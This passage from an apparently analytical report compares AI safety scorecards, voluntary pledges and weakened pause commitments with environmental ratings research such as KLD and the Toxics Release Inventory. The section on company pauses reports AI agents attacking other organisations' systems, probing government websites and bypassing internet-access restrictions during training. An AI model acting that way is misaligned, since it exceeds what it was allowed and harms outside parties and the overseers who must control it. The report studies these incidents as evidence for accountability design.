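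One of Ema and colleagues' interviewees thought companies would have a much stronger reason to take part if shareholders and institutional investors came to value the framework. Investors have already tried to influence companies this way on climate change.

### When investors ask

CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, is a non-profit that sends companies an annual questionnaire about climate change on behalf of institutional investors. Companies are free to ignore it, as they are with the OECD's framework, but unlike the OECD, these investors own part of the company or might buy or sell its shares.

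Shareholders can also put pressure on a company that stays silent by filing a resolution, a formal proposal that all shareholders vote on at the annual meeting. Such resolutions often lose, and many are only advisory, but management has to respond to them in front of shareholders. Even the prospect of a vote can persuade a company to negotiate.

Erin Reid and Michael Toffel (2009), in *Responding to Public and Private Politics*, studied whether shareholder pressure and the threat of state regulation made large American companies more likely to disclose their climate strategies through CDP. A company was more likely to disclose if shareholders had filed environmental resolutions against it, or if they had filed them against others in its industry. Managers apparently saw shareholders target their competitors and disclosed before the same happened to them.

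Companies were also more likely to disclose when a state threatened to regulate their industry or other industries. So the answers CDP received depended partly on pressure it did not create. Its investor-backed questionnaire gave companies a convenient way to respond to that pressure, but it might have drawn far fewer answers in a country where nobody expected climate regulation.

As in similar studies, it is hard to tell whether the pressure caused companies to disclose. Activists may choose companies that are already close to giving way, or industries where disclosure is about to become normal for other reasons. Pressure also spills over to companies that nobody targeted, which makes the comparison less clear. Still, a pattern that appears for both shareholders and governments is more convincing than either result alone.

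Reid and Toffel measured disclosure, not emissions. It is hard to test whether companies that answer CDP go on to emit less, because companies that don't answer may publish no emissions figures. Researchers then need another source, such as government records of individual plants. A fall in emissions could also be the cause of disclosure rather than its result, since a company that has just closed its dirtiest factory may start answering because it has good news to report.

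Emissions are easier to verify than most of what AI companies describe to the OECD, because an auditor can compare a reported tonnage with fuel bills and production records. How well a company manages the risk of losing control of a model has no comparable unit, and an auditor can check little in a sentence about the company's commitment to red-teaming. Investors who wanted to copy CDP for AI would do better to ask for things that can be counted, such as the number of serious incidents, how many days outside testers had with a model before release, and how often the company overruled its own safety staff.

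Investors would also have less leverage over some of the companies. Shareholder resolutions suit listed companies with many outside owners, such as Microsoft and Amazon. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so shareholders can embarrass him with a resolution but can't pass it without his support. A privately held developer such as Mistral has no public annual meeting, so its investors would have to apply pressure through the board or the terms of their investment.

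Reid and Toffel's results on regulation weaken the case for replacing a law with a voluntary questionnaire. If companies answer partly because they fear regulation, a government that promised to rely on questionnaires instead would remove one of their reasons to answer.

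## Scored pledges and safety frameworks that were later weakened

A company's questionnaire answers only describe the company, but its promises also give outsiders a standard to judge it by. Leading AI developers made two sets of voluntary public commitments, which no law enforces, first to the White House in 2023 and then at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Several groups have since scored what the companies did.

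### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. The companies said they would keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues, but the White House created no way to monitor whether they did.

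*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 signatories on 30 indicators, each a phrase from the original commitments. A company earned a point if its own published documents showed that it had done what the phrase described. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76 per cent of the marks before discussing the rest. The evidence runs to the end of 2024.

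The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 per cent. Apple came last with four points, or 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on securing their model weights, averaging 17 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, meeting two of the three indicators each. One passage of the study gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but that can't be right, because only five companies scored at all and none met all three indicators, so the average could not exceed 20.8 per cent.

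A company that scored zero here didn't necessarily have poor security. The companies had promised to protect their weights, not to publish how they did it, and too much detail would help a thief. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators, so others could probably have disclosed more. The promise also made little sense for some signatories, most of which don't develop their own models.

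The highest marks are even harder to interpret. Companies averaged 92 per cent for marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because companies that made no such models got the points automatically. Four of the 30 indicators concern this commitment, so a company could gain up to 13 percentage points from a promise that didn't apply to it. Other promises were so vague that almost any effort counted. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

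Companies seem to have kept the promises that suited them. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for every type of risk named in the commitments, and only they had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

The study can't show how much of this the commitments caused, because nobody had scored the companies before they signed. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to what the White House asked for. If so, the pledge partly described what those companies already did. The scores appeared two years after the first companies signed and covered a single period, so they also can't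 show whether being scored made any company keep its promises.

The same problem arises outside AI safety. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed an accord on deceptive election content that 27 companies had signed a year earlier. It concluded that voluntary commitments were no substitute for enforceable regulation and outside oversight.

### Who published a safety framework

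The Seoul commitments were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that set out the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable and how it would stay below them. According to the UK government, which co-hosted the summit with South Korea, the companies also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay below those thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed this but told Computer Weekly that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

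Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and agreed to publish their frameworks by the AI summit in Paris, which opened on 10 February 2025. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined them that month, days before the deadline (MLex, 2025).

It is easy to check whether a company has published a document, so this was a fair test of a voluntary promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled within about two months of the deadline, lists 11 companies with a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's was only a draft, which the company did not finish until August 2025. Nvidia published its own by May.

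*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones, as having failed to honour the commitment. Six of the eight, including Mistral, Inflection AI and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had published no framework. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

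Twelve of the 20 companies eventually kept the simplest part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard in a tracker released shortly after the deadline. It concluded that most of the original 16 companies had failed on at least one component, including Meta, even though it had published a framework. The criticism evidently did not persuade Mistral, which still had no framework 16 months after the deadline.

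### How good are the frameworks?

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework gets between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, and firm commitments earn more than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria form four equally weighted groups. The table shows the five companies with the most capable models at the time, plus G42, an Emirati company that came third.

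| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
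| Best existing text on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

As the last row shows, a company that copied the best passage any of the 12 had written on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Immature science therefore can't fully explain the low scores. The gap is largest in governance, where companies could borrow most of what they lack from banks or airlines. Eight of the 12 frameworks, for example, don't mention an executive responsible for risk.

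No company promises to let outside testers publish their findings without interference, or defines the maximum risk it would accept in terms an outsider could verify. Both commitments would matter a lot in a dispute. Plans for keeping control of a misaligned model are even weaker, and mostly describe research the companies hope to do.

The percentages should not be taken too literally, because the benchmark describes an ideal, not what companies could reasonably have achieved by 2025. It also comes from a paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, worked on the assessment. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. They publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 marks, so readers can check for favouritism.

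A good score for a safety framework may also be a poor guide to how the company behaves. SaferAI places Meta just above Google DeepMind because Meta's text is more explicit about how a model could contribute to a disaster, while most other graders put Google DeepMind well ahead. xAI promised in its framework to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without a system card. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic and G42 have promised to commission independent reviews, though Anthropic's would check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked.

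### Did the scores make companies tighten their text?

A company can improve its framework without new technology, and SaferAI suggests specific improvements for each criterion, so poor marks could prompt companies to improve the text.

There is little sign that companies' safety ratings improved in 2025. In ratings that SaferAI published early that year, Anthropic scored 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. None of the five scored higher in a later study, where two scores were unchanged and three were lower by a point or two. Differences this small may only reflect how the researchers applied their criteria, and the companies had only a few months to rewrite their policies.

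Two of them rewrote their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, and both made important passages vaguer. xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards and to telling law enforcement about certain threats immediately. Under the final version, the company "may" give outside testers certain material and "may" notify the authorities. The draft also included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the framework xAI published in August no longer contained them.

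Google DeepMind's safety framework had a measurable threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, such as doubling the rate of progress seen between 2020 and 2024. The company replaced this with the words "substantially accelerating". It also stopped naming the three internal councils that review safety decisions and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". It lost marks for these changes, but its overall score stayed at 20 per cent, probably because the new version also covered more types of risk.

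Neither company clearly explained why it made the changes. Some may have been sensible corrections, since a first threshold can easily be wrong. But xAI removed thresholds that its newest model had just crossed, which looks much more like avoiding a promise than learning from experience.

### A scorecard run by one person

AI Lab Watch shows how fragile outside scrutiny can be. Zach Stein-Perlman ran this scorecard on his own website and rebuilt it from scratch in May 2025. It covered a wider range of conduct than SaferAI's, and its results were harsher for some companies, with Google DeepMind getting 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

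Stein-Perlman (2025) admitted in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it displayed so many numbers, he replied that they conveyed real information and were much better than nothing. He didn't claim in the announcement that the scorecard had changed any company's behaviour.

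AI Lab Watch had its clearest influence on other graders. It was the source of the comparison between Grok 4 and xAI's abandoned thresholds. The Future of Life Institute used the site's record of companies' safety research for its own index, and took the index's criteria for safety frameworks from SaferAI. This avoids duplicated work, but the three scorecards share some of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

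Stein-Perlman last updated the site on 15 September 2025, so the institute had to add later research itself for its 2026 edition. The biggest change to any company's framework came five months after that update.

### How four companies weakened their pause pledges

A pause pledge is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if it reaches a dangerous threshold before adequate safeguards are ready. Such pledges were once standard in safety frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed conditions for halting development among the features the frameworks shared. The table shows how the four companies at the top of the institute's 2026 index retreated from their pledges.

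| Company | Earlier pledge | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable | Version 3.0 (February 2026) drops the promise to pause alone and makes a pause depend partly on competitors |
| OpenAI | Would continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was below "critical" (2023) | May relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (2025) |
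| Google DeepMind | Would put development or deployment on hold, or take other steps, if safeguards were not ready (2024) | Following its own framework may depend on whether other developers do the same (2025); may weigh a model's added risk against competitors' models |
| Meta | Would stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk (2025) | New framework (April 2026), which reviewers say retreats from the pledge |

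Anthropic's reversal drew the most attention because its Responsible Scaling Policy had been the first document of this kind. The company had called it a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

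Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops by itself, developers with weaker safeguards set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Under the new version, Anthropic also publishes roadmaps for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models, with some outside review of the reports. In effect, the company replaced a promise about what it would do with a promise to disclose more. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind.

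The earlier pledge already had an exception. Version 2.2 of the policy said that if a competitor went ahead without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Most other companies had also hedged their pledges. Their 2025 frameworks typically said that the company "may consider" a pause, or would pause "as appropriate", and left the final decision to company executives.

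OpenAI said that before using this exception to relax a requirement, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly, and check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also kept a rule against developing a "critical" model further until it had specified suitable safeguards. Stein-Perlman called the rewritten framework "clearly better" than the old one but "totally inadequate", especially on the risk that a model pursues goals of its own. OpenAI's leaders can still accept the remaining risk themselves. They can also overrule the company's safety advisers, a power the index's reviewers objected to.

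Google DeepMind made an argument similar to Anthropic's. It described the safety of advanced AI as a global public good and said some safeguards would be worth much less to society if only one developer adopted them. The Future of Life Institute reports no explanation from Meta. The institute's reviewers said Meta had backslid on pausing and had given its board no power over model releases.

The reviewers mainly criticised the four companies as a group. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Another objected that all the developers now excuse themselves from strict rules when competitors don't follow similar ones. If each company measures itself against the others, weaker safeguards at one give the others a reason to weaken their own.

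### Is a conditional pledge more honest?

A defender of the new wording could reply that a company under heavy competitive pressure was never going to stop for long while its rivals continued. If so, the old promise misled people. Employees may have joined because of it, and politicians may have seen a law as less urgent. With a conditional pledge, they at least know what to expect.

Anthropic could have kept its old commitments on paper and ignored them when they applied, and it would probably have scored better in the meantime. Graders who score documents reward bold promises whether or not the company means them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their own assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. Laws that punish a company for breaking its own framework create the opposite incentive, to promise as little as possible.

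Being honest about a weak promise doesn't make it stronger, and the condition attached to it matters. If two developers each promise to pause if the other does, both must stop once each can see that the other has, and neither has to sacrifice its position. Such an offer could be more useful than a unilateral promise that nobody believes. Most of the companies' clauses instead set out when a developer may relax its safeguards, and don't require it to pause when its competitors agree to.

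In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, however, each proposal depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. Nobody said what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide, so no company can yet be in breach of its proposal.

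The conditional wording is therefore more honest, but developers who use it also concede much of the critics' case. If they are right that stopping isn't viable unless their competitors stop too, they need something that binds all developers, which a better grade can't do.

### What did make companies pause

Within weeks of the July 2026 index, which had criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for retreating from their pause pledges, both companies paused some of their work. They attributed the pauses to security incidents, so the timing alone doesn't show that the index influenced them.

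In July OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably attacked another company's systems. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In this type of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

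At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured security tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. A month later, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent in training bypassed restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. The two accounts differ on which incident was decisive,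 but neither attributes the pause to a grade.

Safety frameworks may have had some influence on OpenAI. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. This is roughly how a framework is supposed to work, with a company stopping as it approaches a threshold until its safeguards are adequate. But OpenAI had discovered the attack by its own agents less than three weeks earlier, so it is hard to separate the framework's influence from the incident's.

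These pauses also weaken the argument that no company can afford to stop alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted valuable work without waiting for an international agreement. However, most of the interruptions were partial and lasted only weeks, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. The old pledges could have required a company to stop until it had developed adequate safeguards, which might have taken years. A short pause to repair a security failure costs much less, and is little evidence of whether a company would accept a long one.

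Unsurprisingly, companies respond more to incidents than to grades. An incident has identifiable victims, exposes a specific fault that engineers can try to fix, and can bring lawsuits and investigations. None of this is true of a poor grade for risk governance, even when the weakness it identifies later causes an incident.

Relying on lessons from incidents is a poor way to manage the most serious risks, though. Aviation became safer partly by learning from crashes. Stelling and colleagues warn that some harms from AI, such as the release of an AI-designed biological weapon, could be irreversible or global, which would leave companies little chance to learn from the first one.

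## Environmental ratings of companies and factories

Researchers studying environmental ratings have found unrated companies for comparison more easily than researchers studying AI have. KLD Research & Analytics, an American agency that rated companies for investors, added many firms to its list in 2001 and again in 2003. KLD did not choose these firms based on how much they polluted, so researchers could compare them with firms it still did not rate.

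KLD's environmental rating had 14 yes-or-no items. Seven were "strengths", such as a strong pollution-prevention programme, and seven were "concerns", such as large recent fines or unusually high toxic emissions. KLD's analysts used regulatory filings, company reports, the press and conversations with managers. A company could not avoid a rating by refusing to cooperate, as Microsoft and others did with the transparency index in 2025.

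Investors acted on these ratings. *Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007) reports that funds based on KLD's ratings held more than $10 billion, and that 15 of the world's 25 largest institutional fund managers used its research. When KLD downgraded Coca-Cola in 2006 over its labour and environmental practices in developing countries, the pension manager TIAA-CREF sold more than $50 million of the company's shares. None of the AI graders reports a comparable case.

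### What happened to newly rated firms

KLD had rated the companies in two stock indexes, the S&P 500 and its own Domini 400, since 1991. It added the Russell 1000, a list of the largest American public companies, in 2001 and the Russell 2000, which covers the next 2,000 by size, in 2003. The firms had no say in whether they were rated. Chatterji and Toffel followed 653 companies from 1999 to 2004. KLD never rated 258 of them. Another 66 received a poor first rating, meaning at least one concern and no strengths. The other 329 rated firms had a mixed, good or blank first rating.

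Chatterji and Toffel used difference-in-differences, as the Los Angeles restaurant study did, with never-rated firms as the comparison group. They adjusted for each firm's sales, assets, staff and number of reporting plants, and for anything that affected all firms in a given year. They measured emissions as the total pounds of toxic chemicals that a company reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

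Poorly rated firms reduced the logarithm of their emissions by 0.643 more than never-rated firms did. As a percentage, that is:

*1 − e^(−0.643) ≈ 47 per cent*

The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, at roughly 14 to 68 per cent. The table converts the main results in the same way. Before the expansion, "dirtier" firms emitted more per dollar of revenue than the median firm in their industry, and "cleaner" firms emitted less.

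| First rating | All firms | Dirtier firms | Cleaner firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | -47% | -52% | +7%* |
| Mixed, good or blank | +34%* | +44%* | +60%* |

*Change in emissions relative to never-rated firms. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant.*

Chatterji and Toffel also counted the penalties each firm received under nine federal environmental laws. The penalty rate at poorly rated firms fell by about 43 per cent relative to never-rated firms. This is useful support because regulators impose penalties, whereas companies report their own emissions.

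### How convincing is the experiment?

Firms got a rating because KLD expanded its coverage, but they got a poor one because of their own records. A firm with a large fine in 2000 could be rated poorly in 2001 because of that fine, and would probably have had fewer fines in the following years even without the rating. Similarly, a firm could be rated poorly after an unusually dirty year and then pollute less even without the rating. The ideal comparison would be with unrated firms that KLD would have rated poorly.

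The results for dirtier firms come closer to this, because they compare 47 poorly rated firms with 63 unrated firms that also polluted heavily for their size. The gap remained in this comparison, and also when Chatterji and Toffel used only firms that KLD rated at some point in the period.

They also checked whether the groups had followed similar trends before the expansion. Emissions relative to sales had moved similarly, but penalties relative to sales had been falling faster at the firms KLD was about to rate. That difference disappeared after they removed seven unusual firms. The check covered only the change from 1999 to 2000, and the restaurant study shows how much a longer history can change the results.

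The percentages may be unreliable because a few firms that stopped reporting emissions could have a large effect on the average. Many researchers add one to a firm's emissions before taking the logarithm, because the logarithm of zero doesn't exist. A drop from 10,000 pounds to 5,000 then counts as a fall of 0.7 in the logarithm, while a drop from 10,000 pounds to zero counts as a fall of 9.2.

Even so, this is much better evidence than anything available for AI. It has a comparison group, a source of new ratings that the firms didn't control, and two measures of conduct. It doesn't show whether the improvements lasted, because the data end in 2004, at most about three years after a firm's first rating.

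### Cheap improvements and heavy regulation

Dirtier firms probably responded more because they had easier things to fix. Some of the changes that companies have reported to the EPA are simple. An electronics company replaced the solder in its plating baths every 24 months instead of every 18. An electrical equipment firm reduced its margin of error in cutting copper wire from 10 per cent to 7. At one chemicals company, supervisors started walking round every four hours to look for leaks. A factory that has already made the simple changes may need expensive new technology to cut pollution further.

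Only 14 of the cleaner firms had a poor rating, so the evidence that they didn't respond is too imprecise to rule out a large improvement. Even so, Chatterji and Toffel sensibly conclude that governments should help poor performers find low-cost improvements as well as shame them. An AI index could similarly give a badly graded company a model whistleblowing policy or a test it can run, along with the grade.

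In the published version of the study, Chatterji and Toffel found that firms in highly regulated industries were also more likely to improve after being rated. They had expected a stronger response from firms that had more to gain from improving. A chemical company that regulators can inspect and fine benefits more from a cleaner record than one they rarely visit. It may also worry that a bad rating will attract an inspector.

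### When KLD rated a firm's competitors

Rating a company's competitors can also affect that company. Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, studied 252 firms during the same expansion. They identified each firm's competitors from the product descriptions that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, then calculated the share that KLD rated. For each extra percentage point of competitors rated, the firm's emissions were about 6.6 per cent lower on average.

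They expected this for several reasons. When KLD rates more of an industry, investors and customers have more alternatives to a badly rated firm, and managers can see whose methods to copy. Unrated firms may also expect to be rated next. Similarly, non-union employers have offered better pay and conditions to keep unions out.

The effect depended on the firm's own rating and on the industry:

| Firm's own rating | Less regulated | More regulated | Less competitive | More competitive |
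|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | No clear change | Lower emissions | No clear change | Lower emissions |
| Mixed, good or neutral | Lower emissions | Lower emissions | Lower emissions | Lower emissions |
| Unrated | No clear change | Lower emissions | No clear change | No clear change |

*Association between a larger share of rated competitors and the firm's own emissions.*

The top row matters most for AI because public grading is supposed to work on the worst performers. Poorly rated firms reacted to their rated competitors only if they faced heavy regulation or strong competition. Sharkey and Bromley conclude that the possible reaction of consumers, competitors and regulators "seems to give teeth to ratings".

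This may help explain why xAI and DeepSeek did not respond to their poor grades, even though both could presumably have made many easy improvements, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. Competition among AI companies encourages such improvements only if customers or investors penalise bad safety grades, and there is little sign that they do.

The peer results are less reliable than those for newly rated firms. Taken literally, they imply that rating another 10 per cent of a firm's competitors would halve its emissions, which is hard to believe. Sharkey and Bromley could not adjust for each year separately because KLD's expansions coincided too closely with 2001 and 2003. They used a steady time trend instead, so other events in those years may have affected the results.

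Poor ratings made up only about 70 of Sharkey and Bromley's 854 annual observations, and they split those 70 or so further by industry. One odd result was that, in competitive markets, a poorly rated firm with an average share of rated competitors seems to have polluted more than an unrated firm. Sharkey and Bromley suggest that such firms may have decided to put market success ahead of the environment, but with so few observations, the result could also be due to chance.

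Sharkey and Bromley tested whether the firms really polluted less or only reported less by comparing firms based in states that inspect many facilities with firms based in states that inspect few. If firms were lying, the reported reductions should have been smaller where inspectors were more likely to catch them, but the reductions were no smaller in those states. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the inspection figures date from 2009, several years after the emissions data, and a company's factories may be in a different state from its headquarters.

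### When a good rating made firms do less

KLD also rated companies on charitable giving, but these ratings backfired, as Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos describe in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog). In the early 1990s KLD labelled a company generous if it gave at least 1.5 per cent of its pre-tax profits to charity. One of KLD's founders hoped that companies without the label would give more.

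The companies that received KLD's label cut their giving by about 25 per cent, from just over 2 per cent of profits to about 1.5 per cent. They had given more than the others for many years before KLD rated them, so the drop was probably not a return to normal after an unusually generous year.

Lewis and Carlos think managers were afraid of looking too generous, rather than complacent. Many investors at the time believed companies should maximise shareholder returns, and a public label drew attention to money that wasn't going to shareholders. Lewis and Carlos found that analysts and institutional investors eventually penalised companies with favourable ratings.

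Their explanation is plausible, but a simpler one also fits the figures. A company that wanted to keep the label as cheaply as possible would cut its giving to 1.5 per cent, close to the final average, while one that wanted to lose it would cut further. The distribution of individual companies around the threshold would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### How the findings fit together

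The fall in emissions and the philanthropy result are consistent, because in both cases companies seem to have moved towards what investors wanted. A poor environmental rating can be a sign to investors of future clean-up costs, outdated equipment or fines, and cutting waste sometimes saves money, so KLD and ordinary shareholders would both want the company to improve. But KLD wanted companies to give more to charity, while many shareholders wanted them to give less.

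The two emissions studies disagree about firms with better ratings. Chatterji and Toffel found no improvement among these firms. Their estimates point towards higher emissions, though this could be due to chance. Sharkey and Bromley found that better-rated firms cut emissions relative to unrated firms, by an amount not significantly different from the cut at poorly rated firms. Most of the better-rated firms had neither strengths nor concerns in their ratings, so neither study provides much evidence about the effect of real praise. Chatterji and Toffel's result deserves more weight here because they adjusted for each year separately.

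Shareholders have good reason to want an AI company to protect its model weights from theft, because the weights are valuable. They may be less willing to delay a profitable model for more testing. A high grade for caution could even worry investors who think the company is falling behind, though there is no evidence that this has happened. Anyone designing an index should still consider who might be worried by a high grade.

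### The law behind the ratings

KLD, a private company, got much of its information from the government. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2009) found that KLD's concern ratings were fairly good summaries of past environmental performance. Chatterji and Toffel attribute much of the ratings' ability to predict future performance to data that KLD took from government databases. Without fines and compulsory reports, KLD's analysts would have had to rely much more on what companies chose to tell them.

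Researchers also depended on the law for their data. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986. Facilities in certain industries must report to it every year if they have more than 10 employees and handle more than a set amount of any of about 650 chemicals. Companies calculate their own figures, but the EPA inspects sites and can fine those that break the reporting rules. Firms that KLD had never rated also had to report, which gave the studies a comparison group. If reporting had been voluntary, many unrated or badly rated firms might have been missing from the data, leaving researchers unable to tell whether ratings reduced pollution.

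Both studies added up the pounds reported in the inventory without weighting them by toxicity, the same shortcut journalists took when they named the "worst polluters". The results therefore show a change in practice, which no AI index has shown, but they don't establish how much less harm people suffered.

Chatterji and Toffel suggest that the government should compel companies to hand over data and outsiders should make it useful. This was already happening with the inventory. The EPA published the figures on two fairly obscure websites, and the campaign group Environmental Defense built one that was easier to use. A team of academics put the data on a map.

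Indonesia's government publishes colour ratings of factories' environmental performance through its PROPER programme. Chatterji and Toffel cite research finding that the plants with the worst ratings made the largest cuts in water pollution, much as poorly rated American firms did. This fits the idea that grading works best on poor performers, although the dirtiest plants also have the most room to improve. The finding is weaker evidence for a private index, because factory managers may read a bad government rating as a warning that the regulator will act.

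### What could anyone measure at AI companies?

Safety benchmarks are the closest thing AI has to emissions data. Outsiders can run the same tests on many companies' models, which makes benchmarks better in one respect than figures companies calculate for themselves. But benchmarks measure only how a model responds to a fixed set of prompts. The results in the 2026 index, for example, contained no sign of the Grok image scandal.

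Incident counts would be a closer measure of real harm, but they are easy to misread. Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three outside organisations may mean that it had worse controls than its competitors, or that it looked harder for breaches. Requiring every developer to report would only partly solve this, because a company can't report what it never detects. Regulators would also need to specify what companies must look for and how long they must keep their logs.

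Incident counts would also need a denominator. Researchers can compare a factory's emissions with its sales, and they should likewise compare an AI company's incidents with how much its models are doing. A hundred cases of agents getting round their restrictions in a million runs is a better record than ten cases in a thousand, but outsiders rarely know the number of runs.

Factories release chemicals every day, so a reduction soon appears in the annual figures. Some of the most serious AI risks have no such figures, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a better safety framework prevented. Researchers would have to use warning signs, such as how often a model tries to deceive its testers, and then show that these predict something worse.

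Even with perfect data, there would be very few companies to study. The Future of Life Institute grades only nine, and Chatterji and Toffel still had a wide margin of error with 66 poorly rated firms. Comparisons within each company would help. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel did something similar with thousands of industrial sites, studying how they responded when the EPA added new chemicals to the inventory.

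An AI regulator could create a similar opportunity by phasing in what companies must report. In the first year, developers might have to disclose only how often their agents bypass security controls. From the second, they would also have to disclose how often their models deceive testers. Researchers could then check whether each problem declined once companies began reporting it. Companies would have to record both from the start, even while one set of records remained private, so that researchers had earlier figures for comparison.

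## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The Toxics Release Inventory has also let researchers test a code of conduct that an industry wrote for itself. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the company soon had another leak in West Virginia. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox. People who didn't live near a plant didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so accidents at careless companies also hurt the reputations of careful ones.

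The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Members ratified it in October 1989, and companies had to adopt it to stay in the association. By 2000 chemical industries in 45 countries had their own versions, as Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report.

The association wanted to restore trust, but it also expected stricter regulation after the leaks. Michael Givel, a researcher who read its confidential documents, concluded that the programme was a publicity effort to prevent new rules. Companies might still clean up to avoid a law, so the programme could have worked even if that was its motive.

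### What members promised

Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices in total. The codes covered pollution, chemical process safety, employee health, transport, products, and emergency planning with neighbouring communities.

Responsible Care's codes required companies to adopt practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

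Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never done so. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association held back partly because competition law restricts how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

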